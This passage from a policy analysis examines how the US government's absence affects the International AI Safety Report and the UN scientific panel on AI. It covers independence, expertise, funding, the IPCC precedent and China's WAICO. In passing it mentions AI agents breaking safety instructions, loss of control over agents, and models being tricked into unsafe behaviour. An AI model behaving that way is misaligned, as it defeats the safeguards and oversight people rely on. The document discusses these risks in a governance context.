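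Some critics would not accept this defence. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that warnings about extreme danger work as free advertising, because customers take them as a sign of how powerful the product is. On that view, mild and alarming findings both help the industry, so almost nothing the members could write would count as evidence of their independence. Publishing the amount and conditions of each donation would be a fairer test than guessing from the tone of the text.

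### Objections to the July 2026 report

Salvaggio mainly objects to the Panel's definition of AI. He compares it with earlier official definitions and finds that the definitions have gradually come to omit the people who build the systems.

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How the definition treats autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
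| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in how much they have |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| The Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

The Panel's members write that AI systems "perceive, learn and act". If a company's hiring software rejects older applicants, a lawmaker who starts from the 2019 wording will ask who set the software's objective, while one who starts from the Panel's wording may ask what the software learned and overlook the company that chose the data and sold the product.

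Salvaggio is right about the wording, but the OECD removed "human-defined" in 2023, before the Panel existed. The rest of the July report also makes the developers' role clear. The Panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. A legislator who copied only the definition into a bill could still do some damage. The Panel's members could fix this by adding a sentence to their next report.

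The Panel's members warn that developers largely design the tests of their own models. Tucker and colleagues make the more serious criticism that the members then rely on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers, or from people close to them, without explaining how they correct for this. The criticism is fair, although the report's chart of benchmark results uses data from Epoch AI, a research group outside the big developers. Reviewers can label each result by who produced it, even if they can't assess tests that outsiders have never been able to run.

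Tucker and colleagues also think the members smoothed over their disagreements, even though their mandate requires members to record them. The United Nations report does include some conflicting studies. It cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. But readers do not learn which findings the members disagreed about.

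Tucker and colleagues ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more space than the everyday harms of existing systems, and observe that these priorities match the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity. But Bengio chairs the Report, co-chairs the Panel and helps to lead LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, so his view of which risks deserve attention reaches readers through several channels. The Panel also drew on the Report's findings, so a government should not count agreement between the two bodies as two independent opinions.

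American officials would probably object most to how the Panel's members write about the UN. The members state as a premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on cross-border risks of this scale, and they suggest that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the Panel's own proposal, which overstates a cautious sentence. Still, research on AI cannot establish which institution should deal with it, and a panel that promises not to prescribe policy would do better to leave such claims out.

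UN staff may have had some influence on the Panel's work. Oweke writes that governments wanted to confine the UN to administrative help, partly because its agencies compete for mandates and donors. Three staff members from the United Nations University helped edit the July report and answered to the Panel on content. The report also lists nine rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but not whom they answered to. Tucker and colleagues want the scientific work clearly separated from the secretariat, because the office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy mandate.

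### Why government approval makes estimates cautious

Bengio defends the Panel's distance from governments. He told reporters in July that "the truth gets distorted" when facts mix with people's preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's climate summary as an example.

This could also happen with AI. Scientists might write in a draft summary that AI agents often break safety instructions, and a government that is home to a large developer might ask for "have sometimes done so in laboratory tests" instead. Every government has to agree, the session is running late, and the weaker phrase is also true, so the others accept it. The changes tend to weaken findings because the governments with the most to lose from a finding have the strongest reason to keep arguing. At the IPCC, this mainly affects the summary, and the long chapters still contain the original estimates.

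Scientists who need each other's agreement settle on cautious wording even when governments aren't involved. Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The Panel's need for agreement should usually make it understate AI's dangers, whereas Trump and Kratsios think that experts exaggerate them. The Panel would exaggerate only if most members shared that bias from the start, and people who study AI risks for a living may be more worried than others.

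One remedy is to publish the text before anyone negotiates over it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) recommended that working groups release their reports as preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. Readers could then see what changed between the draft and the final version.

### What American participation could mend or worsen

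No public evidence shows that a company or government has rewritten a finding in either assessment. The Report has clearer rules than the Panel, though it too relies heavily on one chair and on evidence from developers. The Panel's written rules protect it well from governments, but it has done too little to show that it is also protected from companies and donors. A government can reasonably use the Panel's findings if it checks who produced the evidence behind them.

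The United States could do the most good by pressing for better disclosure and funding rules. Tucker and colleagues assign responsibility for funding rules and conflict-of-interest checks to member states and the UN Secretariat, so the General Assembly's review in 2027–28 would be a natural time to raise them. American diplomats could ask for published declarations, a committee to examine them, and a common fund in place of national donations. Britain and the EU have already called for independence, so they would find it awkward to refuse. Voting against all 40 members gave the UN no specific fault to correct. A request for these changes would, and it would carry more weight if Washington said it would accept the Panel once the UN had made them.

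American officials could also make the assessors less dependent on what developers choose to share by publishing more of the government's own test results. Giving the assessors those results in confidence would be much less useful, because readers would then have to trust the government's uncheckable claim instead of a company's.

Other faults would remain whatever the United States did. The four company employees applied as individuals and can serve until 2029, and an administration that wants American companies to lead in AI is unlikely to demand their removal. There is also no method yet for calculating how likely an AI disaster is. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it down into failures of known parts and giving each a probability, but general-purpose AI systems can fail in too many ways for that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and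 colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Most analysis of catastrophic risk is still qualitative. American participants might argue about how likely a disaster is, but they would have no better way than anyone else to calculate it.

American participation would make the assessments worse if Washington made control over the wording a condition of returning. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, and CAISI's staff have instructions to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. With a veto, the US government would be in much the same position as an oil producer approving a climate summary. Even without a change in the rules, Bengio's team could do similar damage by softening a finding in the hope of an American endorsement.

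## What the absence of the US government does to the assessments

Without the US government, the Report and the Panel could lose expertise, evidence, money, authority and influence over policy. American scientists, companies and foundations can make up for some of these losses, but only the government can make up for the others.

### Expertise

The table below counts contributors by employer, not by nationality. Someone counts as American-affiliated if their main employer is a university, company, think tank or nonprofit with its headquarters or parent company in the United States. Independent contributors do not count as American-affiliated, nor do people at four organisations that are international or hard to assign to a country: Epoch AI, AI Collaborative, the engineering association IEEE and the International Monetary Fund.

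The figures for the Report come from the contributor lists that the UK government published in January 2025 and that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. "Writers" includes lead writers and chapter leads, and "senior advisers" are researchers who review the draft. The figures for the Panel come from the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| Group | American affiliation | Total | Share |
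|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2025 Report | 14 | 30 | 47% |
| Writers, 2026 Report | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Senior advisers, 2025 Report | 11 | 32 | 34% |
| Senior advisers, 2026 Report | 9 | 24 | 38% |
| Members of the Panel, 2026 | 11 | 40 | 28% |

The share of writers from American institutions fell from nearly half to under a third. It still fell, from 16 of 30 to 11 of 33, if the four omitted organisations are counted as American.

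The refusal to endorse the Report probably did not cause this decline, because news of it came only in February 2026. Bengio's team planned the second edition between February and July 2025. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Berkeley were already on the team in November 2025, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues published an interim update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

The change in topics is a better explanation. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the second largely left them out. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon, known for measuring how much energy AI models use, wrote for the first edition but not the second. There was also much ordinary turnover. Only four of the 14 writers from American institutions returned, and six new ones joined. Two of the writers who left, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, still commented on the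 second edition as informal reviewers.

Eleven of the Panel's members work for American employers, but only Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer serve as US nationals. Hoda Heidari, for example, teaches at Carnegie Mellon and wrote for the first edition of the Report, but the UN lists her under Iran. Two other members have looser ties to American institutions. Maria Ressa is also a professor at Columbia, and Tuka Alhanai works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. The limit of two members per nationality would have prevented even a friendlier US government from adding a third American citizen.

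Neither edition of the Report lists a writer or senior adviser who works for a US federal agency. The government nominated only one person, a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, who in the first edition was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. The assessments have therefore lost very little expertise. A nominee would have been useful mainly for access to colleagues who test American models.

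### Evidence about American models

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%, according to the United Nations report. American institutions also produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else.

These figures show how much of what the assessors study is in the United States, but not that the US government holds the evidence. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models in 2025, and much of what assessors would like to know is in those companies' files. The compute figure is also a poor guide to who can test a model, because testing usually takes far less computing power than training. A British or Singaporean laboratory can test a model if the developer gives it access.

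| Evidence | Who holds it | How it can reach assessors |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety tests | The developer | Company publications and comments on drafts |
| Activity inside a closed model | The developer | Evaluators to whom the developer gives deeper access |
| How people use a closed model after release | The developer | Anonymised summaries, for which there is no common standard |
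| US government tests before release | The agencies and, in some cases, the developer | Publication by the agency or developer, unless the results are classified |
| Scores on public tests | Anyone who can use the model | Papers by universities and groups such as Epoch AI |
| Harmful incidents | Usually the developer and the victim | Their own accounts, and databases at the OECD and MIT |

Outsiders know least about models that a company has not released. The Panel's members write that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. If a company gives a model only to a few partners, university researchers can't test it, and assessors have to rely on the company, its partners or a government for information.

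Companies release this evidence mainly through their own publications. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models. The Panel's reference list includes Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the Report's second edition but was not among the industry reviewers of the first, in which the US government took part.

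The first edition shows the limits of relying on companies for information. The team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note about the results, but he wrote that there was no public information on how o3 performed in the real world, and that the evidence could neither confirm nor rule out major new risks. A Commerce Department official was on the Expert Advisory Panel at the time, but if the US government knew more about o3, the note did not include it.

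The Report's writers can also cite any findings published by the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American frontier models, sometimes before release. Nine people from the Institute worked in the secretariat for the Report's second edition, but that does not entitle the writers to confidential results. Such results would be of limited use anyway, because the review's readers need to be able to check its sources.

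This route depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration asked developers to withhold unreleased models from the Institute, but later dropped the request. If it had not, the Report would have lost results from one of the few public bodies able to test these models early, and that could have done more damage than the missing US endorsement did.

The assessors have probably lost little evidence so far from the US government's absence, because secrecy rules limit what an American nominee could tell them. The potential loss is much larger, because CAISI could run the same test on models from all five developers it has agreements with and publish the comparison. Outside researchers could do that only for models they can use.

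### Money

The Report relies on the UK government, which Bengio thanked in the first edition for "outstanding operational support". The secretariat grew from ten people for the first edition, eight from the British institute and two from Mila, to 14 for the second, while the United States was pulling back. Neither edition mentions US government funding that the Report could have lost.

The Panel, which the UN must support within existing resources, is in a weaker position. When António Guterres presented the 40 candidates to the press in February 2026 (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*), a journalist reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue. Another asked why he was confident that the United States would pay its dues. Guterres replied that "obligations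 are obligations" and said he was sure the UN could find funding for the Panel.

He was right about the first report, although the secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without its four donors. One of them, Omidyar, is an American philanthropy, so the Panel received American money, though not from the US government. UN agencies also lent staff.

Unpaid American dues could still hurt the Panel indirectly, because if a shortage forced the agencies to cut jobs, they would have fewer staff to lend. But the Panel costs little by UN standards, since its members meet mostly online, and a few willing governments could pay for it. Losing a current backer would hurt both bodies more, especially if it were Britain, which has no obvious replacement as host of the Report.

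### Authority

Some consider the American refusal largely symbolic, since the Report did not depend on US support. Others argue that any international forum does better with American engagement, because most leading AI developers are based in the United States and other governments notice what it does. Bengio published the Report without US support but would have preferred the widest possible consensus.

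The contributor lists support the first view. In November 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that 30 countries had representatives on the Expert Advisory Panel, though they may have reused that figure without checking it. The February edition lists 29, the same countries as in the first edition except the United States. If the November figure was accurate, the United States came off the list within about three months. China, India, the European Union and every other government stayed.

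American backing was not very visible even in 2025. French and British ministers wrote a foreword to the first edition, and the United States was one name in an alphabetical list. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and a minister in another country who read it might not have noticed that the United States was missing.

The US government's absence matters more to readers who know about it. The government has not explained its decision, so these readers can't rule out that American officials found a mistake in the text, a doubt that a published objection could have settled.

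A country that refuses can also damage its own authority. When the administration announced its withdrawal from the IPCC, the climate scientist Robert Kopp said that it sent a message that the United States "is not interested in having evidence-based policy", according to Rutgers University's *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty*. Kopp has been a lead author for the IPCC and is not neutral, but the same logic could apply to AI. An American diplomat who disputes a finding may have less influence if the US government refused to endorse any of the findings.

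The Panel never had much American authority to lose. It draws its standing from the General Assembly's large majority for its members.

### Use

An assessment is useful only if someone acts on it, and the US government can do more about frontier AI than any other government because most of the developers are under its jurisdiction. If the Report's next edition found that a common safeguard often fails, a ministry in Chile could stop buying products that rely on it, but US federal agencies could press the developers to fix it before release. If the agencies ignored the finding, the assessment would be less useful.

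There is little evidence that federal officials have stopped reading the assessments. At least one commented on drafts of the second edition, and a White House adviser attended the Geneva meeting where the Panel presented its findings. State legislators can also use an assessment without federal permission, as California's SB 53 showed.

The assessments still seem to be used outside the United States. Participants in a July 2026 forum, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought that international meetings were converging on a common view of AI risks, partly because of the Report and the Panel's report. Some also credited the Panel with widening the UN's discussion of AI beyond helping poorer countries build capacity, to include safety and security. At the Geneva meeting, the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline. These are impressions from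 people who follow AI policy closely, some of them anonymous, and they don't show that any government changed a decision.

Countries with few experts of their own have the most reason to keep reading the assessments, because an assessment without American backing is still far more useful to them than none. The United Nations report cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Even most advanced economies lack technical staff who can keep up with the field.

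### The IPCC after the American withdrawal

The IPCC provides the best available evidence of what happens when the United States leaves an international assessment, because it began withdrawing from the IPCC almost two years ago and participants have recorded many of the effects.

The US government's absence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began in February 2025, when governments met in Hangzhou, China, to agree on the outlines of its next three main reports. The State Department sent no one, according to Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025). NASA's chief scientist, Kate Calvin, was due to attend as co-chair of the working group on limiting climate change, but stayed away after the administration reportedly ordered government scientists to stop work on IPCC assessments (The Edge Singapore, 2025).

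NASA also ended its funding for the working group's technical support unit, which gives the report's authors scientific and technical guidance and was partly based in the United States. The working group still had its scientists, but the cut left fewer people to help them.

The US government missed both of the IPCC's plenary sessions in 2025, its first absences since the panel's founding in 1988. In March of that year, ten American universities and research institutes formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which the American Geophysical Union (AGU) hosts. As registered IPCC observers, they could nominate experts, which the State Department had stopped doing. AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* reports that members submitted more than 280 nominations in April 2025. In December they nominated another 33 people for a report on methods for carbon removal and storage.

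The administration announced its formal withdrawal in January 2026, in the order on 66 international organisations. The Alliance said that more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts would keep their IPCC roles. Calvin remained a co-chair even though the administration had fired her from NASA.

The IPCC's loss of American expertise is harder to measure because the counts differ. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite Trump, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports* counts 46 American authors on the three main reports in the current cycle. The figure for the fifth cycle, which ended in 2014, was 210. But *The IPCC's turbulent life after Trump* gives 74 for the sixth cycle and more than 70 for the current one. The Alliance's figure of more than 70 includes review editors and committee members, which may explain part of the difference. On either count, most of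 the fall from 210 seems to have happened before Trump returned to office, and the United States still had more authors than any other country when the IPCC selected them.

Those authors need money to travel, and one scientist told Inside Climate News, for *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out*, that authors would have to find it themselves. The Alliance and AGU have since raised funds. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* reported that philanthropists had paid for the five Americans writing a report on cities to attend meetings in person.

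Replacing a government's contribution to the central budget is harder. In July 2025 the IPCC secretariat asked member countries to give more. It also cut staff travel and left a post vacant. By March 2026 the budget was under significant pressure because of the American withdrawal, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). A plenary session in Addis Ababa ended in October without agreement on money for 2027. In November, scientists working on the reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026). Governments agreed on the 2027 budget on 4 December.

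The IPCC's member governments have still not agreed on when to publish the main reports, but the US absence is not the cause. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the dispute had lasted nearly three years, so it began before Trump's second term. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted the reports finished by 2028, in time for that year's climate summit. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya wanted more time, arguing that haste would harm scientific rigour and make it harder for some countries to take part. A US delegation might have strengthened one side or the other.

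### Which lessons apply to AI

The IPCC's experience suggests that the assessments can keep American expertise without the US government. American scientists kept working after their government left, and AI researchers face fewer obstacles than climate scientists did, because they need no nomination to write for the Report or apply to the Panel. The Report's main writing team also had no federal employees whom a stop-work order could have removed. Universities don't need to build an AI version of the climate alliance, and they couldn't fill the American place on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel anyway, because only a government can nominate someone for it.

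The IPCC's experience with funding partly applies to the Panel. Both rely on voluntary contributions, and the IPCC's budget shows how quickly a shortage can disrupt planning. But the IPCC lost a member that had supported it for decades, while the Panel started without US government donations and so had none to replace.

The Panel has no close equivalent to the quarrel over the IPCC's timetable. As Oweke points out, the Panel has no plenary of member states, so governments can't delay a report by disagreeing about its date.

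The Panel's age may be a reason for caution, since its members have served for less than a year. A speaker interviewed in *US Leaves Top Climate Science Body* (2026) thought the American exit from the IPCC would do less damage now than it would have done 30 years ago. The IPCC now has wide government support, and half its authors come from the global South. The speaker was not sure that the IPCC would have survived in the same way if the United States had left in 1995. Unlike the early IPCC, the Panel began its work against American opposition, so its survival does not seem to depend on the United States, though poor funding in its first few years could leave it weak.

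The timing of a return also differs between the IPCC and the Report. The IPCC plans to finish its current cycle in late 2029, after Trump's term ends, so a new president could rejoin before the final report. An administration that stays away from the Report for four years would miss about four editions, but the United States could rejoin with any new edition instead of waiting for a long cycle to end.

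The IPCC is least useful as a comparison on access to evidence. Its authors mostly review published research, which they can read whatever the US government does, although American cuts to climate science will leave them with less of it in future. AI assessors often need results that a company or an agency has never published. The IPCC's rules allowed universities to replace the State Department as a source of nominations, but universities cannot obtain CAISI's unpublished tests unless CAISI or the developers agree to release them.

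## Does American absence strengthen China's position?

American officials argue that China can use international bodies to gain influence over American technology. Supporters of participation reply that the United States gives China that influence by staying out. Neither claim can be tested until its proponents specify what China would have influence over.

The officials' claim is testable if it means that Chinese officials or experts can change what the Report or the Panel publishes, or can use the findings to get rules imposed on American companies. The assessments should then contain passages that suit Beijing and that the evidence doesn't support. The reply is testable if it means that China has gained something it would not have gained with the United States present, such as a change in the Panel's agenda or a new partner in a Chinese-led body.

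Both claims assume that a government's place in these bodies gives it real power. But China's nominee to the Report can only advise Bengio, and governments have no seats on the Panel. If China has little influence through these bodies, it gains little from American absence.

### China's conduct in the Report and the Panel

China has kept its place in both bodies at little cost. It nominated an adviser to the Report and was still on the 2026 edition's list of countries, which no longer included the United States. It also voted to appoint the Panel's members but did not donate to their first report.

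After that vote, China's delegate urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" in its work, according to the United Nations summary. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and oversee AI. The delegate also wanted the Panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. This was political pressure on scientists, but it was mild and public. The European Union and India later made requests about the Panel's topics too, and the members can ignore all of these requests.

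Wang Jian, one of the panel's two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Alibaba makes Qwen, a widely used family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But four other members work mainly for large American technology companies, so American business is at least as well represented as Chinese business.

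China, like the United States, did not join the September 2026 call by more than 20 governments for mandatory testing of frontier models, so it did not use the American absence to lead the campaign for stricter rules. Xi Jinping can still sound more cautious than Donald Trump without supporting such rules. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

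### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more diplomatic effort into a body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed by the end of the month. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported 38 signatories in August.

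WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Its Council of members will take decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. WAICO's three priorities are training and joint research for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these involves reviewing research on risks, so WAICO can't replace the Report or the Panel.

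Participants in the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised said that WAICO had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. They called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Some of these criticisms are better supported than others.

- **Members.** No EU or G7 country has joined, and neither has India. But ten of the 29 founders are African, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, so the remark about Africa is wrong.
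- **Rank.** Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Most of the eight later signatories sent only their ambassador or another diplomat in Beijing, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows.
- **Commitments.** This criticism is the strongest. In August WAICO's members had not settled its leadership, and little was known about its funding.

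At the launch, China promised developing countries about 5,000 training places, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. The Next Web cautions that the number of places comes from state media and that nobody has confirmed it independently. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly gives a common name to work that China already does with individual countries. Her comment appears in CEIAS's collection of expert views, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

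The American refusals of February 2026 probably did not lead to WAICO's creation, because China had already proposed it. Xi set out its principles in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when the Biden administration was about to back the Report at Bletchley. Li proposed the organisation a month before the United States let the Panel's founding resolution pass. The refusals could at most have persuaded more countries to join.

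WAICO's members don't simply follow Beijing either. Kenya belongs to the Network of testing institutes alongside the United States, and Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica. The leaders of both countries signed the September call, which China did not join.

### Chinese and American priorities in the July 2026 report

If China had steered the Panel, the preliminary report would be the best place to find signs of it. The table compares some of the report's subjects with what the two governments have said they want.

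| Subject in the report | Chinese priorities | American priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal capacity to influence AI development | Close match: China asked for this emphasis | Weak match, though the report says wider access to computing power would open markets for suppliers |
| Concentration of AI in a few firms and countries | Match: Xi says no country should monopolise AI | Awkward: the administration wants American dominance |
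| Open-weight models | Mixed: users keep control of their data, but can remove safeguards | Mixed, for the same reasons |
| Surveillance and "authoritarian capture" | Awkward | Close match: Lauren Lovelace gave a similar warning |
| Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Match: Xi wants cooperation on security risks | Close match: CAISI tests for both |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Match: Xi wants AI under human control | Mixed: the Action Plan funds research on control, but Trump dismisses the most extreme warnings |
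| Conflicting national rules and their costs | Mixed: China defends each state's right to choose its own path | Match: officials complain about burdensome rules |
| Sustainable Development Goals | Match: WAICO's members promise to support them | Awkward: the US rejected this language in 2025 |

The United Nations report is closer to China's position on development. It devotes a section to the "AI divide", which it defines partly as a lack of capacity to influence how AI develops. It also notes that a developer of open-weight models can't revoke a user's access, and mentions the "coercive power" of a supplier that can withdraw computing support. A Chinese diplomat could quote both passages against American export controls.

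But the Panel's agreement with China is not evidence of Chinese influence. Developing countries wanted help with capacity long before China's delegate spoke in February. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Panel could have reached the same emphasis by looking at where the world's computing power is.

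The report also contains material that a Chinese government editor would probably have cut. It says that AI has expanded the capacity for "population-scale monitoring and societal control". It also warns that developers of open-weight models, on which China's AI diplomacy depends, can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, since anyone can retrain the model.

Fudan's commentary, which gives a Chinese view of the report, praises the Panel for putting developing countries at the centre of governance but calls for more on shared computing power and data, and on the geopolitics of chip export controls. If Beijing had been able to direct the text, export controls would have been an obvious subject to expand. The commentary also says that the report credits the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek with advancing open AI, though the report's passage comparing open and closed models names neither.

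American participation would probably not have changed much of this. A friendlier US government could have made requests in the General Assembly, as China did, but it would have had no more control over the text than China has.

China also has a way to publish assessments that doesn't depend on the UN. In November 2026 a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the first report in a planned annual series. The three led a group that included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as some European researchers. The group found that crime, false information and failures in critical systems were the most pressing risks, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe were still poorly understood. Unlike Bengio's team, they recommended responses, including tests for dangerous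 capabilities before deployment. Of the 24 countries whose preparedness they examined, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

These findings overlap a good deal with the Report's, and foreign officials who already trust the Report have little reason to switch to the series. But the series gives China an assessment whose scope and timing an organisation in Beijing can decide. The series would become more important if the Report lost its British funding.

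### Diplomacy, standards and exports

China has gained more in diplomacy than in the findings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The American vote against the Panel, which set the United States against almost every other country, helped China present itself as the more cooperative of the two leading AI powers. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

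This gain is real but hard to measure, because Guterres would probably have attended a signing by 29 UN members whatever Washington had done. China also benefits from the contrast with the United States without having to accept any limits on its own developers.

The United States and China also compete over AI standards. Tanner and colleagues report that in July a Chinese government research academy asked organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. The United States already influences testing methods through the Network, and endorsing the Report would not have increased that influence. The greater risk for Washington is that WAICO's members adopt Chinese standards along with Chinese training, though SESEC says it is an open question whether they will.

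Exports probably matter most to China's position, although the assessments affect them least. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked in the top three on one index of performance and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead on governance would lack traction without such models. Reported downloads of Qwen differ widely, from nearly one billion in total to three billion in six months, and downloads are a poor measure of users. But Qwen is far ahead of the open models from Google and Meta in The Next Web's figures.

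Blablová suggests that governance norms may spread through models and infrastructure rather than documents. If a ministry builds its services on a Chinese model, its staff will learn to use that model's tests, documentation and safety settings. The US government could influence that choice mainly through the price and availability of American models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica partners wanted reassurance about access after Washington held back an Anthropic model, and several firms were turning to Chinese models because American ones were less accessible or affordable.

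China could weaken its own position in the same way. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that Chinese companies may struggle to fund new models because they can't charge much for ones that anyone can run for free.

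### What developing countries and Europe gain or lose

Developing countries have gained attention from both powers, as well as a free assessment that takes their problems seriously. The UN report notes, for example, that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may miss local kinds of fraud, such as a mobile-money scam in East Africa. A test designed in California or Shanghai would include little about such a scam.

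The paper also warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. This applies to Chinese models as well as American ones. Open weights reduce the danger of suddenly losing access, but a country without skilled testers still can't check the models it has downloaded. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

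Developing countries could lose the most if they had to choose a side. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reports that the State Department drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the American statement on AI opportunity that they could not join both camps, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web notes that the draft names neither China nor WAICO, and that officials had not sent it by mid-August. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to belong to both groups. A country like it would have to give up either access to American technology or Chinese training and investment. It could still use the Report and the Panel's findings whichever side it chose, which is a good reason for both powers to leave those bodies out of their rivalry.

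European governments compete with China over norms more directly. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, argues that China builds parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal, and that this competes with the EU's rights-based approach. He calls Serbia's decision to join WAICO a wake-up call. Georgia supported an EU statement in February that welcomed the Panel and stressed its independence, then signed the WAICO agreement in July, so its government evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

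American absence may matter most to Europe when the General Assembly reviews the Panel in 2027–28. Developing countries may again ask for governments to have more say over it, as they did in the original negotiations. If American diplomats stay out of the review, European governments will have to defend the Panel's independence without their most powerful ally. Their absence could help China here, because governments would be negotiating the Panel's rules rather than just commenting on a text.

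### Evidence that would support either claim

American officials would have a much better case if the Panel's early drafts became public and showed that a well-supported passage on surveillance was removed after Chinese or Russian members objected. They would also need to show that the removal harmed American interests, and the members' nationalities alone do not prove either point.

The best test of the claim that American absence helps China will come in May 2027, when governments meet in New York to hold the second Global Dialogue and review the Global Digital Compact. They might redirect the Panel from risk towards capacity-building, or give themselves the right to approve its text. If the United States skipped the negotiations that led to such changes, records of who proposed and resisted each one would show whether China had filled the gap. If the United States took part but failed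 to prevent the changes, its earlier absence would be a weaker explanation for them.

Interviews with officials from countries that joined WAICO after February 2026 could establish whether the American votes and refusals affected their decision, or whether they joined for the training, the models and good relations with Beijing. Researchers could also count how often governments cite the World Internet Conference's assessment over the next few years. If ministries that once cited the Report began to cite the Chinese series, and gave the missing American endorsement as a reason, China would have gained scientific authority from the American absence.
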